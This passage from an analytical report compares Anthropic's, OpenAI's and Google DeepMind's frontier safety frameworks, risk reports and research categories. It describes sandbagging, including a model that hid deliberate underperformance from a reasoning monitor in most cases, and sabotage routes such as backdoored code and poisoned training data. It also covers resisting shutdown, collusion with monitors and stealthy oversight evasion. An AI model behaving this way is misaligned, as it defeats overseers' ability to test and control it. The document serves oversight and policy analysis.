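| What starts the process | A notable gain in capability, or six months of accumulated improvements | A planned deployment that might cross a threshold whose risks no existing Safeguards Report addresses |
| Main content of the capability report | An argument that the model is far enough below the thresholds | Results of automated tests and notes on interpreting them |
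| If the results are unclear | Anthropic treats the model as having crossed the threshold | The Safety Advisory Group can ask for a deep dive |
| Scope of a safeguards report | One required standard, such as security | The ways one deployment could cause severe harm |
| Test for the safeguards | They meet the criteria of the required standard | They sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm |
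| Who gives advice | Internal teams and outside experts | The Safety Advisory Group, with outside experts if it wants them |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive or a person the chief executive chooses |
| When the company reviews the safeguards again | At least once a year | When it finds evidence that they are not working as expected |
| What the company publishes | Summaries of both reports | Test results and the reasons for deployment, plus information on safeguards for models above the High threshold |

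The most important difference is the burden of proof. If the imagined model had scored 55% on its exam, just below the warning level of 60%, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group could have concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold and recommended no further action. Anthropic's staff would still have had to make a good argument that the model was far enough from the threshold, or else apply the stronger safeguards.

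OpenAI's approach has advantages too. The company releases new models often, and a short report of test results is quicker to produce than a full argument. Its procedure also assigns a standing panel to question the evidence before it reaches the chief executive, whereas RSP 2.0 relied on feedback from various teams and experts.

OpenAI's Safeguards Report is also more closely tied to a particular release than Anthropic's reports were. If OpenAI decides to let customers fine-tune a model, for example, the existing report may no longer apply, even though the model hasn't changed. Anthropic's deployment criteria covered different kinds of access too, including versions with fewer safeguards for trusted users, but the company organized its reports around the standards the safeguards had to meet.

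### Did OpenAI borrow the reports?

OpenAI published version 2 exactly six months after RSP 2.0 took effect, which was enough time to study Anthropic's reports and adopt something similar. The two companies' reports have nearly identical names and divide the subject in the same way.

In the introduction to version 2, OpenAI lists things that had given it a clearer idea of how to approach risks, including "updated frameworks from industry peers". A footnote to that phrase gives the example that "our adoption of Capability Reports and Safeguards Reports parallels Anthropic's updated RSP". The word "parallels" does not itself acknowledge borrowing, but the context comes closer to doing so, because it presents the two reports as an example of what OpenAI had learned from others. The footnote also uses Anthropic's usual name, "Capability Reports", although OpenAI writes "Capabilities Reports"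 elsewhere in the document.

The best evidence against borrowing is the Preparedness Scorecard, which OpenAI described ten months before Anthropic introduced its reports. In its announcement of version 2, OpenAI says that Capabilities Reports were "formerly known as" the Scorecard. OpenAI therefore did not need Anthropic's example to think of assessing a model both with and without safeguards. It had also planned from the beginning for the Safety Advisory Group to review the evidence and for leadership to decide.

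The Capabilities Report is only partly a renamed Scorecard. The Scorecard covered risk both before and after safeguards, while the Capabilities Report covers only what the model can do. OpenAI moved the rest into a new Safeguards Report and replaced the repeated tests with a different method. In the change log of version 2, OpenAI says it is establishing both reports and does not mention renaming the Scorecard.

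OpenAI had a practical reason to create a Safeguards Report in 2025, whether or not Anthropic had one. It said its earlier models had been safe to deploy in the areas it tracked, even without safeguards, because they were not capable enough to pose severe risks. It now expected future models to need reliable safeguards. A company in that position has to record whether its safeguards work, and it could easily decide to do so in a separate document.

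OpenAI therefore probably developed the basic distinction itself and took the names from Anthropic. Anthropic's example may also have encouraged OpenAI to put the evidence on safeguards in a separate report, but this is less certain. There is little sign that OpenAI copied the contents of Anthropic's reports. Anthropic argues in its reports that a model or safeguard meets a standard, while OpenAI traces the ways a particular deployment could cause harm and estimates the remaining risk.

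Anthropic seems unlikely to have taken the distinction from OpenAI's Scorecard. Its first RSP already had separate rules for dangerous capabilities and for safeguards three months before the Scorecard appeared, and Anthropic credited safety cases for the new approach.

### Google DeepMind's equivalent

Google DeepMind also assesses capabilities and safeguards separately, but it did not adopt the two reports. In version 3.0 of its framework, a risk assessment serves the same purpose as the capability report. Google DeepMind uses early-warning evaluations and other evidence, such as external tests, to decide whether a model has reached or will reach a CCL. If it has not, the company considers the severe risk acceptable.

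If a model has reached a CCL for misuse, Google DeepMind develops safeguards and a safety case, which serves much the same purpose as a Safeguards Report on deployment. The safety case can cover how often the model refuses dangerous requests, how well it resists jailbreaks, how many people will have access, and how often people have tried to misuse similar models. The company says this process allows it to assess "residual risk", a term OpenAI also uses.

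Google DeepMind handles security separately. It recommends a security level for each CCL and tests its defences with methods such as simulated break-ins. Anthropic similarly required separate reports on deployment and security. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* says the April 2026 edition also sets out recommended security levels alongside a mitigation approach for each CCL.

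Version 3.0 describes the review of safeguards in more detail than the review of capabilities. An internal governance body has to approve the safety case before external release, but the framework does not specify who must approve a finding that the model has not reached a CCL. That finding is at least as important as the safety case, because a model below every CCL does not need one. Anthropic and OpenAI required senior staff to review the evidence on capabilities.

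The framework is also less specific about publication. Google DeepMind aims to inform the relevant government authorities if a model reaches a CCL and poses a serious risk that the company has not dealt with. The framework does not commit the company to publishing a summary of each safety case, although it does post safety reports on its website with test results and plans for safeguards.

Google DeepMind could have developed this approach without Anthropic's reports. When Google DeepMind (2025) announced version 2.0 of its framework, it described the same sequence of safeguards, safety case and internal review. In the framework, Google DeepMind says it derived this process from a deployment level in version 1.0, which was published five months before Anthropic's RSP 2.0.

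Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, from September 2025, cites both Anthropic's RSP and OpenAI's April announcement, so the company knew of the alternative by then but kept its own terms. This makes the match between Anthropic's and OpenAI's names look less like a coincidence, because a third company with the same problem organized and named its documents differently. One comparison cannot establish how unusual the names are, but it shows that a developer can separate the question of capabilities from the question of safeguards without requiring two reports.

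## What the reports became in practice

Anthropic and OpenAI gave their reports nearly the same names but handled them differently. OpenAI keeps its full Safeguards Report private and summarizes it in a system card, the document it publishes with a new model to describe its tests and safety measures. In 2026 Anthropic replaced its pair of reports with a regular company-wide risk assessment. Google DeepMind, which never adopted the pair, reports on individual Gemini models.

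### The first models to raise serious concern

Anthropic first applied its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model crossed the biological-weapons threshold, but it could no longer rule this out, which was enough under the RSP.

Anthropic published the evidence in two documents. The system card reported the capability tests. In one small trial, participants had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. People using Opus 4 scored 63% on average, compared with 25% for people who had only the internet. A separate report described the ASL-3 safeguards, including more than 100 security controls and classifiers that screened conversations for help with such weapons. Anthropic left Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model it released on the same day, under the lighter ASL-2 safeguards.

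OpenAI faced a similar decision two months later with ChatGPT agent, a system that could browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI treated the system as High in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that it could help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI published its evidence on capabilities and safeguards in a single system card. In OpenAI's tests, a fast filter picked out 96% of the relevant biological content, and a slower model that judged whether the content was dangerous caught 84%.

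OpenAI therefore took the same precaution as Anthropic without having the same rule. It may have been following Anthropic's example, but it also had a good reason of its own, because a company that waits for definitive evidence may get it only after someone has misused the model.

Google DeepMind's early-warning system also produced borderline cases. In August 2025 the company reported in the model card for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think that the model might have reached an alert threshold for chemical and biological weapons. In November it published a separate Frontier Safety Framework report on Gemini 3 Pro. That model solved 11 of 12 hard challenges in an older set of cybersecurity tests, but completed none of the 13 in a newer, harder set from start to finish. Google DeepMind concluded that the model had reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not any critical capability level (CCL).

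| Model | What the company concluded | Where it published the capability evidence | Where it published the safeguards evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | It could not rule out the biological-weapons threshold | System card | Separate report on ASL-3 |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | It would treat the system as High in biology as a precaution | System card | The same system card |
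| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | The model had reached a cyber alert threshold but no CCL | Framework report | No CCL reached, so no safety case required |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | The model was Critical in cybersecurity | System card | The same system card, as a summary of an internal report |

### Safety cases

Engineers have long written safety cases for hazardous systems such as nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms. They divide the main claim, that the system is safe enough, into smaller claims and give evidence for each. Critics can then see which claims the conclusion depends on and look for the weakest.

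The section on sabotage in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) works this way. Anthropic wanted to show that its most capable model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6, was very unlikely to tamper with the company's work in a way that could later lead to a catastrophe. It made four supporting claims:

- Experience with earlier models, and the way Anthropic trains its models, made dangerous goals unlikely.
- Tests had found no consistent dangerous goals.
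- The model could not have undermined those tests.
- The model had limited ability to reason without leaving a readable trace, and limited ability to carry out long, complex tasks.

The third claim supports the second, because a clean test result is weak evidence if the model can deceive its testers. Anthropic then described its monitoring and security, and considered eight ways in which sabotage might happen, such as hiding backdoors in code or poisoning the training data of future models.

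This kind of argument grew out of an older requirement. Besides the capability and safeguards reports, which were inspired by safety-case methods, the RSP called for an "affirmative case" once a model could automate entry-level AI research. In it, Anthropic would have to identify the main risks from a model with goals of its own and explain how it had reduced them. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) was a practice run, written before the requirement applied. It concluded that the risk was very low but "not fully negligible".

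Anthropic decided in February 2026 that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold. But it admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and depended on more subjective judgments than it would like, so it published a sabotage report on the model, as it had promised when it released the previous model. Later that month it dropped the requirement for an affirmative case, though GovAI notes that Risk Reports may include some of the same analysis.

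Google DeepMind uses the term "safety case" more formally than Anthropic, as the name of the document it requires before releasing a model that has reached a CCL for misuse.

OpenAI's Safeguards Report has a purpose similar to that of a safety case, although OpenAI calls nothing by that name in its papers for Astra. Outsiders see only a summary of the report, so they cannot check the whole argument.

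### From single models to the whole company

Anthropic introduced Risk Reports in RSP 3.0, in February 2026, and publishes one every three to six months. Each report covers all its publicly available models, and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than the models in earlier reports. Anthropic still publishes a system card with each new model.

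According to GovAI, the old system gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because crossing one could oblige the company to adopt very expensive safeguards or pause development. In a Risk Report, Anthropic can say that a risk is high without automatically triggering a pause. Anthropic may therefore report risks more candidly, but a worrying report also has fewer consequences.

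For each threat, Anthropic must describe the evidence on its models and safeguards and assess the remaining risk. It must also disclose any important departures from the safeguards it described last time and explain whether the benefits of its work justify the risks. Anthropic did not have to weigh risks against benefits this way in its capability or safeguards reports.

Anthropic can redact the public version to meet legal obligations, protect trade secrets or people's privacy, or withhold information that could help someone cause harm. Since July 2026 it has had to disclose every redaction, and it tries to give a brief reason for each. In the first report, for example, it removed an appendix but left its place in the table of contents.

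The first report is about 100 pages long and covers four threats. Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as "very low", and the risks from sabotage and known types of chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". It rated the risk from new types of weapons as "low", with substantial uncertainty. It also considered how much risk its models added to the risk from other companies' models, and how much risk there would be if every developer had similar models and practices. It concluded that its work had passed "a societal cost-benefit test".

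### What outside reviewers have added

METR had already reviewed two of Anthropic's sabotage reports. For the pilot, Anthropic (2025) gave METR and an internal team all the redacted text and asked them to judge whether the redactions were appropriate. METR (2025) found them justified on balance. It also obtained more private evidence, which led to several revisions of both the report and the review. METR (2026) then reviewed an unredacted version of the report on Opus 4.6.

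Anthropic must get an outside review of a Risk Report only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one, or if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the redactions are so extensive that an outsider could not meaningfully assess the conclusions. The reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic. Anthropic gives them a nearly unredacted version and asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. They must keep confidential information private but can otherwise publish what they like, including criticism of Anthropic's conduct during the review.

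The first Risk Report did not meet these conditions, because Anthropic considered Opus 4.6 far from able to automate research fully. METR (2026) published two reviews of the report's section on automated research anyway, in May 2026, one of the original text and one that took expected changes into account. The second, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, found that Anthropic still had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low. The section was only five pages long, compared with 45 on sabotage.

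METR criticized Anthropic's argument, but the rating could still be correct even if the argument does not support it. The review shows why it is useful to publish an argument as well as test results, since readers could not have judged from Opus 4.6's scores alone whether Anthropic had good reasons for its rating.

### The August 2026 report

Anthropic published its second Risk Report, which is 186 pages long, on 14 August 2026. The report describes the company's position on 15 July, so Anthropic used the full 30 days it allows itself between the date a report covers and publication. The report also covers an unreleased model that was slightly more capable overall than anything Anthropic had released by then, and that outsiders would not have learned about from a system card.

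rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the report's findings on cybersecurity, says that Anthropic's assessments worsened for two of the four threats, though neither went above "low". The rating for misaligned models in high-stakes settings rose from "very low" to "low". The assessment for known types of chemical and biological weapons also worsened, because Anthropic had discovered a gap in its classifiers that had lasted eleven months. A gap that long must have begun by September 2025, so Anthropic had not taken it into account in its February rating.

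According to the same post, the rating for automated research stayed at "low", but Anthropic said it was less confident in that rating because its best tests had become too easy for its models. Anthropic had rated this risk "very low" in its February report, so it may have raised the rating between the two reports.

A company that assesses safeguards only when it releases a model could miss a problem like the classifier gap. The filters might work well at launch and fail later, or fail to cover part of the service. Anthropic's rules now require it to review such failures, but it still has to find them and decide how much to reveal.

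The blogger thezvi was at first sceptical of these reports but now welcomes them in *Anthropic Risk Report*, because Anthropic has revealed alarming information that it did not have to disclose. This view depends on the company not leaving out the worst. In March, GovAI raised a similar concern about the whole system, pointing out that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

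Anthropic may soon have to get an outside review. It disclosed in November that it had met its threshold for automated AI research, and the next Risk Report is due by mid-February 2027. The review will be compulsory if Anthropic concludes that a model in that report crosses the threshold and also redacts the report heavily.

### Astra, OpenAI's first model at Critical

Two days after OpenAI designated Astra as Critical for cybersecurity, on 1 September 2026, it released the model. It could do so because the framework allows the release of a Critical model if OpenAI judges its safeguards sufficient.

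OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers capabilities in one section and gives a public summary of the internal Safeguards Report in the next. The Safety Advisory Group used the full report in making its recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership used it in deciding that the safeguards were sufficient.

A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI thought the score might be inflated because the model had memorized some of the flaws from its training data. OpenAI therefore built another test from flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better on this test than OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol,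 and used two flaws that nobody had reported before.

OpenAI's experts also had Astra attack a browser and an operating system, without giving it any ideas. It broke into the browser after 29 hours, but the experts then realized this copy lacked some of the usual protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to break into the official version. It went from an ordinary user's account to full control of the operating system within 12 hours.

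The results from Irregular, an outside security firm, were more mixed. Astra solved 86 of the firm's 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI could have argued from these results that Astra fell short of Critical, since the threshold refers to many hardened systems, but it chose the more cautious reading.

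The biology results show why companies separate capabilities from safeguards. Astra answered 63% of the questions correctly in one test of practical laboratory knowledge, below the 80% that OpenAI treats as a warning sign, but it had refused to answer many questions. When OpenAI counted the refusals as correct as a precaution, the score rose to 90%. OpenAI treated Astra as High in biology.

The summary of the Safeguards Report covers both the risk that people misuse Astra and the risk that the model takes harmful actions nobody asked for. OpenAI tried to guard against disasters such as a self-spreading attack on widely used software and a break-in at international financial institutions that costs billions of dollars.

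Without other safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This probably overstates the improvement, because OpenAI had designed the jailbreaks to defeat its earlier models. Four outside firms also tested the full set of safeguards, and none found a jailbreak serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria. OpenAI's own automated search did find new jailbreaks, which it then took steps to block.

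OpenAI also reported a weakness that could affect future capability reports. When it told Astra to do badly on a test and hide that it was doing so, a monitor that read the model's reasoning detected this in fewer than 11% of cases. The same monitor had detected it in GPT-5.6 Sol almost every time. OpenAI concluded that it would probably be unable to catch Astra reliably if the model tried to underperform in secret.

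Astra gave deliberately poor results only when instructed to. Such results would make a model look less dangerous, so the problem does not cast doubt on Astra's Critical rating for cybersecurity. It matters more for OpenAI's findings that Astra was below Critical in biology and below High in AI self-improvement. Anthropic's argument about sabotage similarly assumes that the model cannot undermine its tests.

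### Whether rivals have adopted Risk Reports

OpenAI still reports mainly on individual models or families of models. In September 2026 it added two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, to Astra's system card. It gave new test results for both but referred readers to the GPT-5.6 system card for most details of their safeguards.

The Astra card resembles a Risk Report in some ways. OpenAI describes how it protects the model during internal use as well as after release, and includes findings from outside testers. But OpenAI does not assess all its models together, weigh the company's overall risks against its benefits, or rate the remaining risk on a scale such as Anthropic's. It also has not committed to publishing such an assessment at regular intervals. When OpenAI announced in August that it would revise its framework, it said it intended to involve outside organizations but did not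 say what they would do.

Google DeepMind also appears to still report on individual models. GovAI wrote in March 2026 that no other leading AI company explained its decisions to go ahead in the structured way that Anthropic had promised. GovAI hoped other companies would adopt Risk Reports, and noted that companies are already expected to provide broadly similar information under new rules in California and the European Union.

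The closest counterpart that covers OpenAI and Google is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment that also included Anthropic and Meta. METR studied the risk that AI agents used inside the companies would act against their developers' wishes. Like Anthropic's reports, it covers more than a single public release and explains how redactions affect the conclusions. But METR wrote it, and it covers only one kind of risk over a single month. OpenAI and Google were willing to take part in an outside assessment of their internal use of AI, but they have not promised to publish regular reports of their own.

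## Categories for risks still under study

OpenAI has five **Research Categories** for risks that it studies but does not yet have binding thresholds for. One is **sandbagging**, which means deliberately doing badly on a test, as OpenAI's Astra model did when instructed to. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also set aside risks for study in this way.

Such a list names particular risks and commits the developer to researching each one, but does not yet specify which model capabilities would require stronger safeguards. This makes it more specific than a general promise to look out for new dangers. It also differs from a lower threshold, such as the Medium level in OpenAI's beta framework, which marks a lesser degree of a risk that the developer already knows how to grade.

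### OpenAI's search for unknown risks

In December 2023, OpenAI wrote that its four risk areas were "almost certainly not exhaustive" and promised to keep looking for "unknown unknowns". The Preparedness team would follow new research and watch for misuse of OpenAI's products. If it found a new danger, it would draft a change to the framework, summarize the evidence for and against, and send both to the Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI's leadership would then decide whether to add a new category.

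OpenAI could therefore add a newly discovered risk to the framework and give it its own levels from Low to Critical. However, it had no status for a risk that it had noticed but could not yet grade. The sample Scorecard listed unknown unknowns as Low both before and after safeguards. Nobody can test a model for an unidentified danger, so the rating could only mean that the team had found nothing so far. OpenAI left the process out of version 2, though it still reviews its categories periodically.

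Anthropic's first RSP, published three months before the beta, was slightly more specific. In it, Anthropic said it expected to work with specialists on threat models and tests for cyberattacks, among other dangers, "before they present substantial risks", but this statement about future work came with no separate list or rules. The ASL-3 definition was also broad enough to cover a model that greatly increased the risk of a catastrophic cyberattack.

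### Anthropic's investigation list

In October 2024, Anthropic promised to "maintain a list of capabilities that we think require significant investigation". A capability belonged on the list if it could pose serious risks and might need more than the ASL-2 safeguards, but Anthropic could not yet say where to set the threshold or which safeguards to require.

The list had one entry, Cyber Operations. Anthropic defined this as the ability to significantly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive cyberattacks, for example by discovering new chains of software flaws or organizing large intrusions that are hard to detect.

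For this entry, Anthropic committed to consulting experts about how models might help both attackers and defenders, testing its models, and recording any notable results alongside its Capability Reports. It would also consider restricting advanced cyber abilities to certain users or releasing models with those abilities in stages, and it hoped to publish updates about every six months. It could do the testing before or after release, whereas for biological weapons it had to make its case before releasing a model.

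Anthropic planned to set the cyber threshold and safeguards in a future version of the RSP. It also said cyber abilities might never need a higher standard, since defenders can use the same skills to find and fix flaws. It gave no deadline and did not say what evidence it would need to decide. More than two years later, the RSP's main table still has no cyber threshold, though Anthropic continues to study the subject.

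Anthropic left persuasion off the list. It said in a footnote that it was consulting experts on highly persuasive models but did not understand the capability well enough to include it in its commitments. Listing a capability was therefore a modest commitment in itself.

### Google DeepMind's exploratory approach to misalignment

Google DeepMind added an "exploratory section" on deceptive alignment to its framework in February 2025. It defined deceptive alignment as the risk that AI systems purposefully undermine human control. The company gave no opinion on how likely this was and said it only wanted to prepare for the possibility.

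Anthropic had named a risk without setting a threshold for it, but Google DeepMind wrote two thresholds, Instrumental Reasoning Levels 1 and 2. Instrumental reasoning here means working out the steps towards a goal, which could include hiding those steps from the people in charge. Google DeepMind explained in a footnote that its instrumental reasoning section now covered most of the advanced risk from its former autonomy threshold.

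*Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025), archived by AGORA, sets out two arguments for a model's safety, which correspond to the two levels. Below Level 1, the developer can argue that the model cannot substantially undermine human control. Once the model reaches Level 1, the developer has to argue that an automated monitor would catch the model if it tried to escape control. To support this argument, the developer runs a **control evaluation**, in which testers try to defeat the monitor. The model reaches Level 2 when the monitor can no longer pass this evaluation.

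This plan was more developed than Anthropic's, but it became less binding over the next few months. Version 2.0 called automated monitoring an effective mitigation at Level 1. Version 3.0 called it "one possible mitigation" and described the whole section as "illustrative only". It also left misalignment out of the domains covered by Google DeepMind's regular risk assessments.

A risk labelled "exploratory" can still have rules. In the same version, Google DeepMind used the word for its harmful manipulation threshold, which has a recommended security level and conditions for release.

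### OpenAI's five Research Categories

OpenAI introduced its Research Categories in April 2025, along with the five criteria for Tracked Categories. A capability becomes a Research Category if it does not meet those criteria but could still cause or contribute to severe harm. According to OpenAI, a capability may fail to meet the criteria because researchers cannot yet measure it rigorously, or because it causes no harm directly but weakens the safeguards against other risks.

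| Research Category | What the model could do | OpenAI's "potential response" |
|---|---|---|
| Long-range Autonomy | Carry out a long series of actions that could lead to severe harm, such as a cyberattack, without human direction | Require a safeguards report on misalignment if the model is High or Critical in a tracked area |
| Sandbagging | Perform very differently on safety tests than in real use | Find a way of testing that overcomes the problem, or assume a cautious upper limit for the model's true score |
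| Autonomous Replication and Adaptation | Survive, copy itself, resist shutdown, gather resources and commit crimes that add up to severe harm | Make this a Tracked Category |
| Undermining Safeguards | Deceive its overseers, collude with the models that monitor it, or plant flaws in the code of its safeguards | Require safeguards that withstand this behaviour if the model is High or Critical in a tracked area |
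| Nuclear and Radiological | Help someone create a radiological threat, or develop or obtain a nuclear one without detection | Strengthen safeguards in consultation with the US government |

OpenAI makes the same firm commitments for all five categories. It will work out in more detail how each capability could lead to harm, develop better tests, and share summaries of its findings with the public "where feasible". The Safety Advisory Group receives periodic reviews of the research and considers whether the evidence justifies changing the framework or the company's practices.

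The table is less firm, since it lists only potential responses. OpenAI names promotion to a Tracked Category as the response for only one entry, replication, and does not say what a model would have to do to trigger it.

Not every research category would be suited to becoming a tracked category. Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on tests, harms nobody by itself, but it makes the tests for other dangers unreliable. A High threshold for sandbagging would be less useful than a rule that OpenAI must correct for it whenever it tests a model's biological weapons or cyberattack capabilities.

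Nuclear and radiological threats, like the two autonomy entries, had binding thresholds in the beta, where they shared a category with biological and chemical threats. OpenAI said it made the change because much of the knowledge needed to build a working weapon is classified, so it cannot fully study the risk outside a classified setting, and because an attacker would also need fissile material and specialized equipment.

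These are good reasons to think that OpenAI cannot test for the risk well, and that an attacker could not do much with models alone. But they also show that if a risk must be measurable to be tracked, even a severe one can go untracked.

### Google DeepMind's Tracked Capability Levels

In April 2026, Google DeepMind introduced Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs) in version 3.1 of its framework. A TCL is a single threshold below the Critical Capability Levels (CCLs) that calls for a lighter response. It marks the point at which a model might cause "significant but not severe" harm. TCLs are easy to confuse with OpenAI's Tracked Categories, which are whole areas of risk with binding thresholds.

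A TCL is therefore closer to the Medium level that OpenAI had removed a year earlier, but it has more practical effect. OpenAI's beta let the company release Medium models without further safeguards. A model that reaches Google DeepMind's TCL for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons needs safeguards and an assessment of the remaining risk, which an internal body must accept before external release. Google DeepMind adds a safety case to these requirements only if the model reaches a CCL.

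The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* explains that TCLs also differ from alert thresholds. A TCL describes a level of ability that is dangerous in itself, not just a sign that a CCL is near.

The TCL and the CCL for these weapons cover the same attackers and differ only in the amount of harm. Google DeepMind does not explain where significant harm ends and severe harm begins, and the commentary recommends that it do so. OpenAI's Medium and High levels for such weapons were easier to tell apart because they depended mainly on whom the model helped. A model reached Medium if it gave useful help to existing experts, and High if it gave such help to people with basic training. Testers can recruit people from both groups to check which level a model has reached, but they cannot stage attacks of different sizes to compare the harm.

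Google DeepMind has put this TCL into use. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses the CCL and the TCL for these weapons separately. The same chapter has a section on deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, so Google considers it when assessing a binding risk even though its framework has no category for it.

The other TCL, for **stealth and situational awareness**, is defined in almost the same words as Instrumental Reasoning Level 1. Situational awareness is a model's ability to discover and use facts about the setting it runs in. Stealth is its ability to get around basic oversight. A coding assistant might show both if it worked out that reviewers read only its summaries and left a harmful change out of them. A model reaches the TCL when it has enough of both abilities that, without additional safeguards, Google DeepMind cannot rule out its "significantly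 undermining human control".

In September 2025 this level was only an illustration. Now that it is a TCL, Google DeepMind must periodically assess the remaining risk from any model that reaches it. The assessment must cover high-risk uses inside the company, such as building security systems or automating AI research. If the risk from internal use is unacceptable, the company must add safeguards, such as a monitor that reads the model's reasoning.

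This is the clearest case in the three frameworks of a risk moving from study to binding rules, though Google DeepMind relaxed part of its earlier plan. The safety argument in version 2.0 had to hold even if the model was trying to undermine control. Version 3.1 also lets the company accept the risk if it judges the model very unlikely to have the necessary tendencies. It has no equivalent of Level 2, the point at which monitoring a model's reasoning stops working.

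According to the commentary, the stealth threshold is arguably the most important TCL to get right, but its definition is vague and it is unclear which tests would show that a model had reached it. Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) offer one possible answer in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, which presents five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. They argue that a model that fails these tests almost certainly cannot cause severe harm by scheming (secretly working against its developers). None of the frontier models they tested showed a concerning level of either ability.

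Such tests are most useful while models fail them. If a model passes, the developer can no longer argue that the model is incapable of scheming, but the result does not show that it would scheme or would succeed. The developer then has to rely on evidence about the model's tendencies and on its own defences.

### Honest uncertainty or a place to park risks

The main argument for a study list is that it lets a developer be honest about immature science. A threshold written too early may be so low that the company has to pay for safeguards against models that are not dangerous, which is roughly what Anthropic decided about its first autonomy threshold. It may also be too high, in which case a model that stays below it can seem safer than it is. If the developer left the risk out of its framework instead, outsiders would not know that the company was worried about it, and specialists would have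 less reason to work on tests.

The objection is that a company can use the list to acknowledge a risk without having to do much about it. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, examined which actions version 2 requires, encourages or allows. They found that it calls for evaluation of a small minority of AI risks, encourages the release of systems with "Medium" capabilities for enabling severe harm, and allows the chief executive to release more dangerous ones.

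The criticism that the policy covers few risks is weak, because the policy is meant to cover only the most severe harms. "Encourages" also seems too strong for models below High, since version 2 no longer has a Medium level and mostly sets no requirements for such models. But the distinction between what the policy demands and what it allows is useful for judging the Research Categories. The policy requires OpenAI to research them but not to apply the responses in its table. OpenAI also promises to publish "capability evaluations for each Tracked Category" for major releases, but makes no such promise for Research Categories.

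This matters most for sandbagging and undermining safeguards, because OpenAI's binding rules depend on accurate tests and working safeguards. A model that could deliberately underperform on the tests might never trigger the rules, and one that could undermine the safeguards might satisfy the rules and still be dangerous.

OpenAI suggests responding to sandbagging by setting a cautious upper limit on the model's ability, which is sensible but hard to apply. In a hypothetical weapons exam with 100 questions, the company treats a score of 60 as a warning. A model able to answer 70 of the questions gets 30 of those wrong on purpose and scores 40. If testers can identify all 30 deliberate errors, they can count them as correct and set the upper limit at 70, above the warning level. But if their monitor flags only one deliberate error in ten, roughly the detection rate that OpenAI reported for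 Astra, they will add just three answers and set the limit at 43, below the warning level.

OpenAI made a similar correction when it counted Astra's refusals on a biology test as correct answers. Refusals are easy to count, but deliberate mistakes are harder to count because they look like ordinary ones.

OpenAI has done more than its framework requires. It tested Astra for sandbagging, published the poor result, and designed unrequested safeguards against harmful actions. The objection therefore applies more strongly to the framework's text than to OpenAI's conduct. But voluntary work is easier to drop. OpenAI could skip the sandbagging test for its next model without clearly breaking any rule in version 2, but it could not skip the tests for biological weapons. A fixed date for deciding whether to adopt a binding rule would answer much of the objection, but none of the three companies set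 one.

### Who originated the study list

In October 2024, Anthropic became the first of the three companies to publish a separate list of named risks under study, with duties attached. OpenAI's provision for unknown risks was ten months older but did not name any. The published texts do not show that either rival took the idea from Anthropic.

Google DeepMind published its exploratory section less than four months later and cited Anthropic's policy as general background. But it chose a different risk, wrote thresholds for it and proposed a remedy, none of which were in Anthropic's entry on cyberattacks.

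The evidence of borrowing is somewhat stronger for OpenAI. It introduced its Research Categories six months after Anthropic's list, and both companies planned to name a capability, study it and perhaps set a threshold later. But OpenAI credited Anthropic by name only for the reports on capabilities and safeguards. The two lists also have no entries in common, because Anthropic's only item was cyberattacks, for which OpenAI already had binding thresholds. Two of OpenAI's categories are closer in subject to Google DeepMind's section on deceptive alignment, published ten weeks earlier, but OpenAI did not adopt that section's levels or terms.

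Once OpenAI had five criteria for tracking a risk, it also needed a second list for serious risks that did not meet them. Meta's framework partly informed those criteria, so it may have contributed as much to the creation of the Research Categories as Anthropic's list did.

Google DeepMind had probably seen OpenAI's use of the word "tracked", because version 3.1 of its framework links to the announcement in which OpenAI explained its Tracked Categories. But "tracked" is an ordinary word for following a risk, and Google DeepMind gave it a different meaning. The lower tier resembles OpenAI's old Medium level, but Google DeepMind did not cite that level as a model, and OpenAI had already dropped it.

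## Clauses that tie safeguards to competitors' conduct

Most rules in the three frameworks depend on what a developer's own model can do, but a **competitor clause** ties a developer's safeguards to what its rivals do. For example, if a rival releases a dangerous model with weak safeguards, the clause may let the developer weaken its own. A clause can also commit the developer to match a rival's stronger safeguards.

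Clauses that lower safeguards usually rest on **marginal risk**, the risk that a model adds to what other available models already pose. If anyone can get instructions for a known weapon from one chatbot, a second chatbot with the same knowledge may add little danger. But the second chatbot's absolute risk, the chance that someone uses it to cause a catastrophe, could still be high.

### From an emergency exception to a general clause

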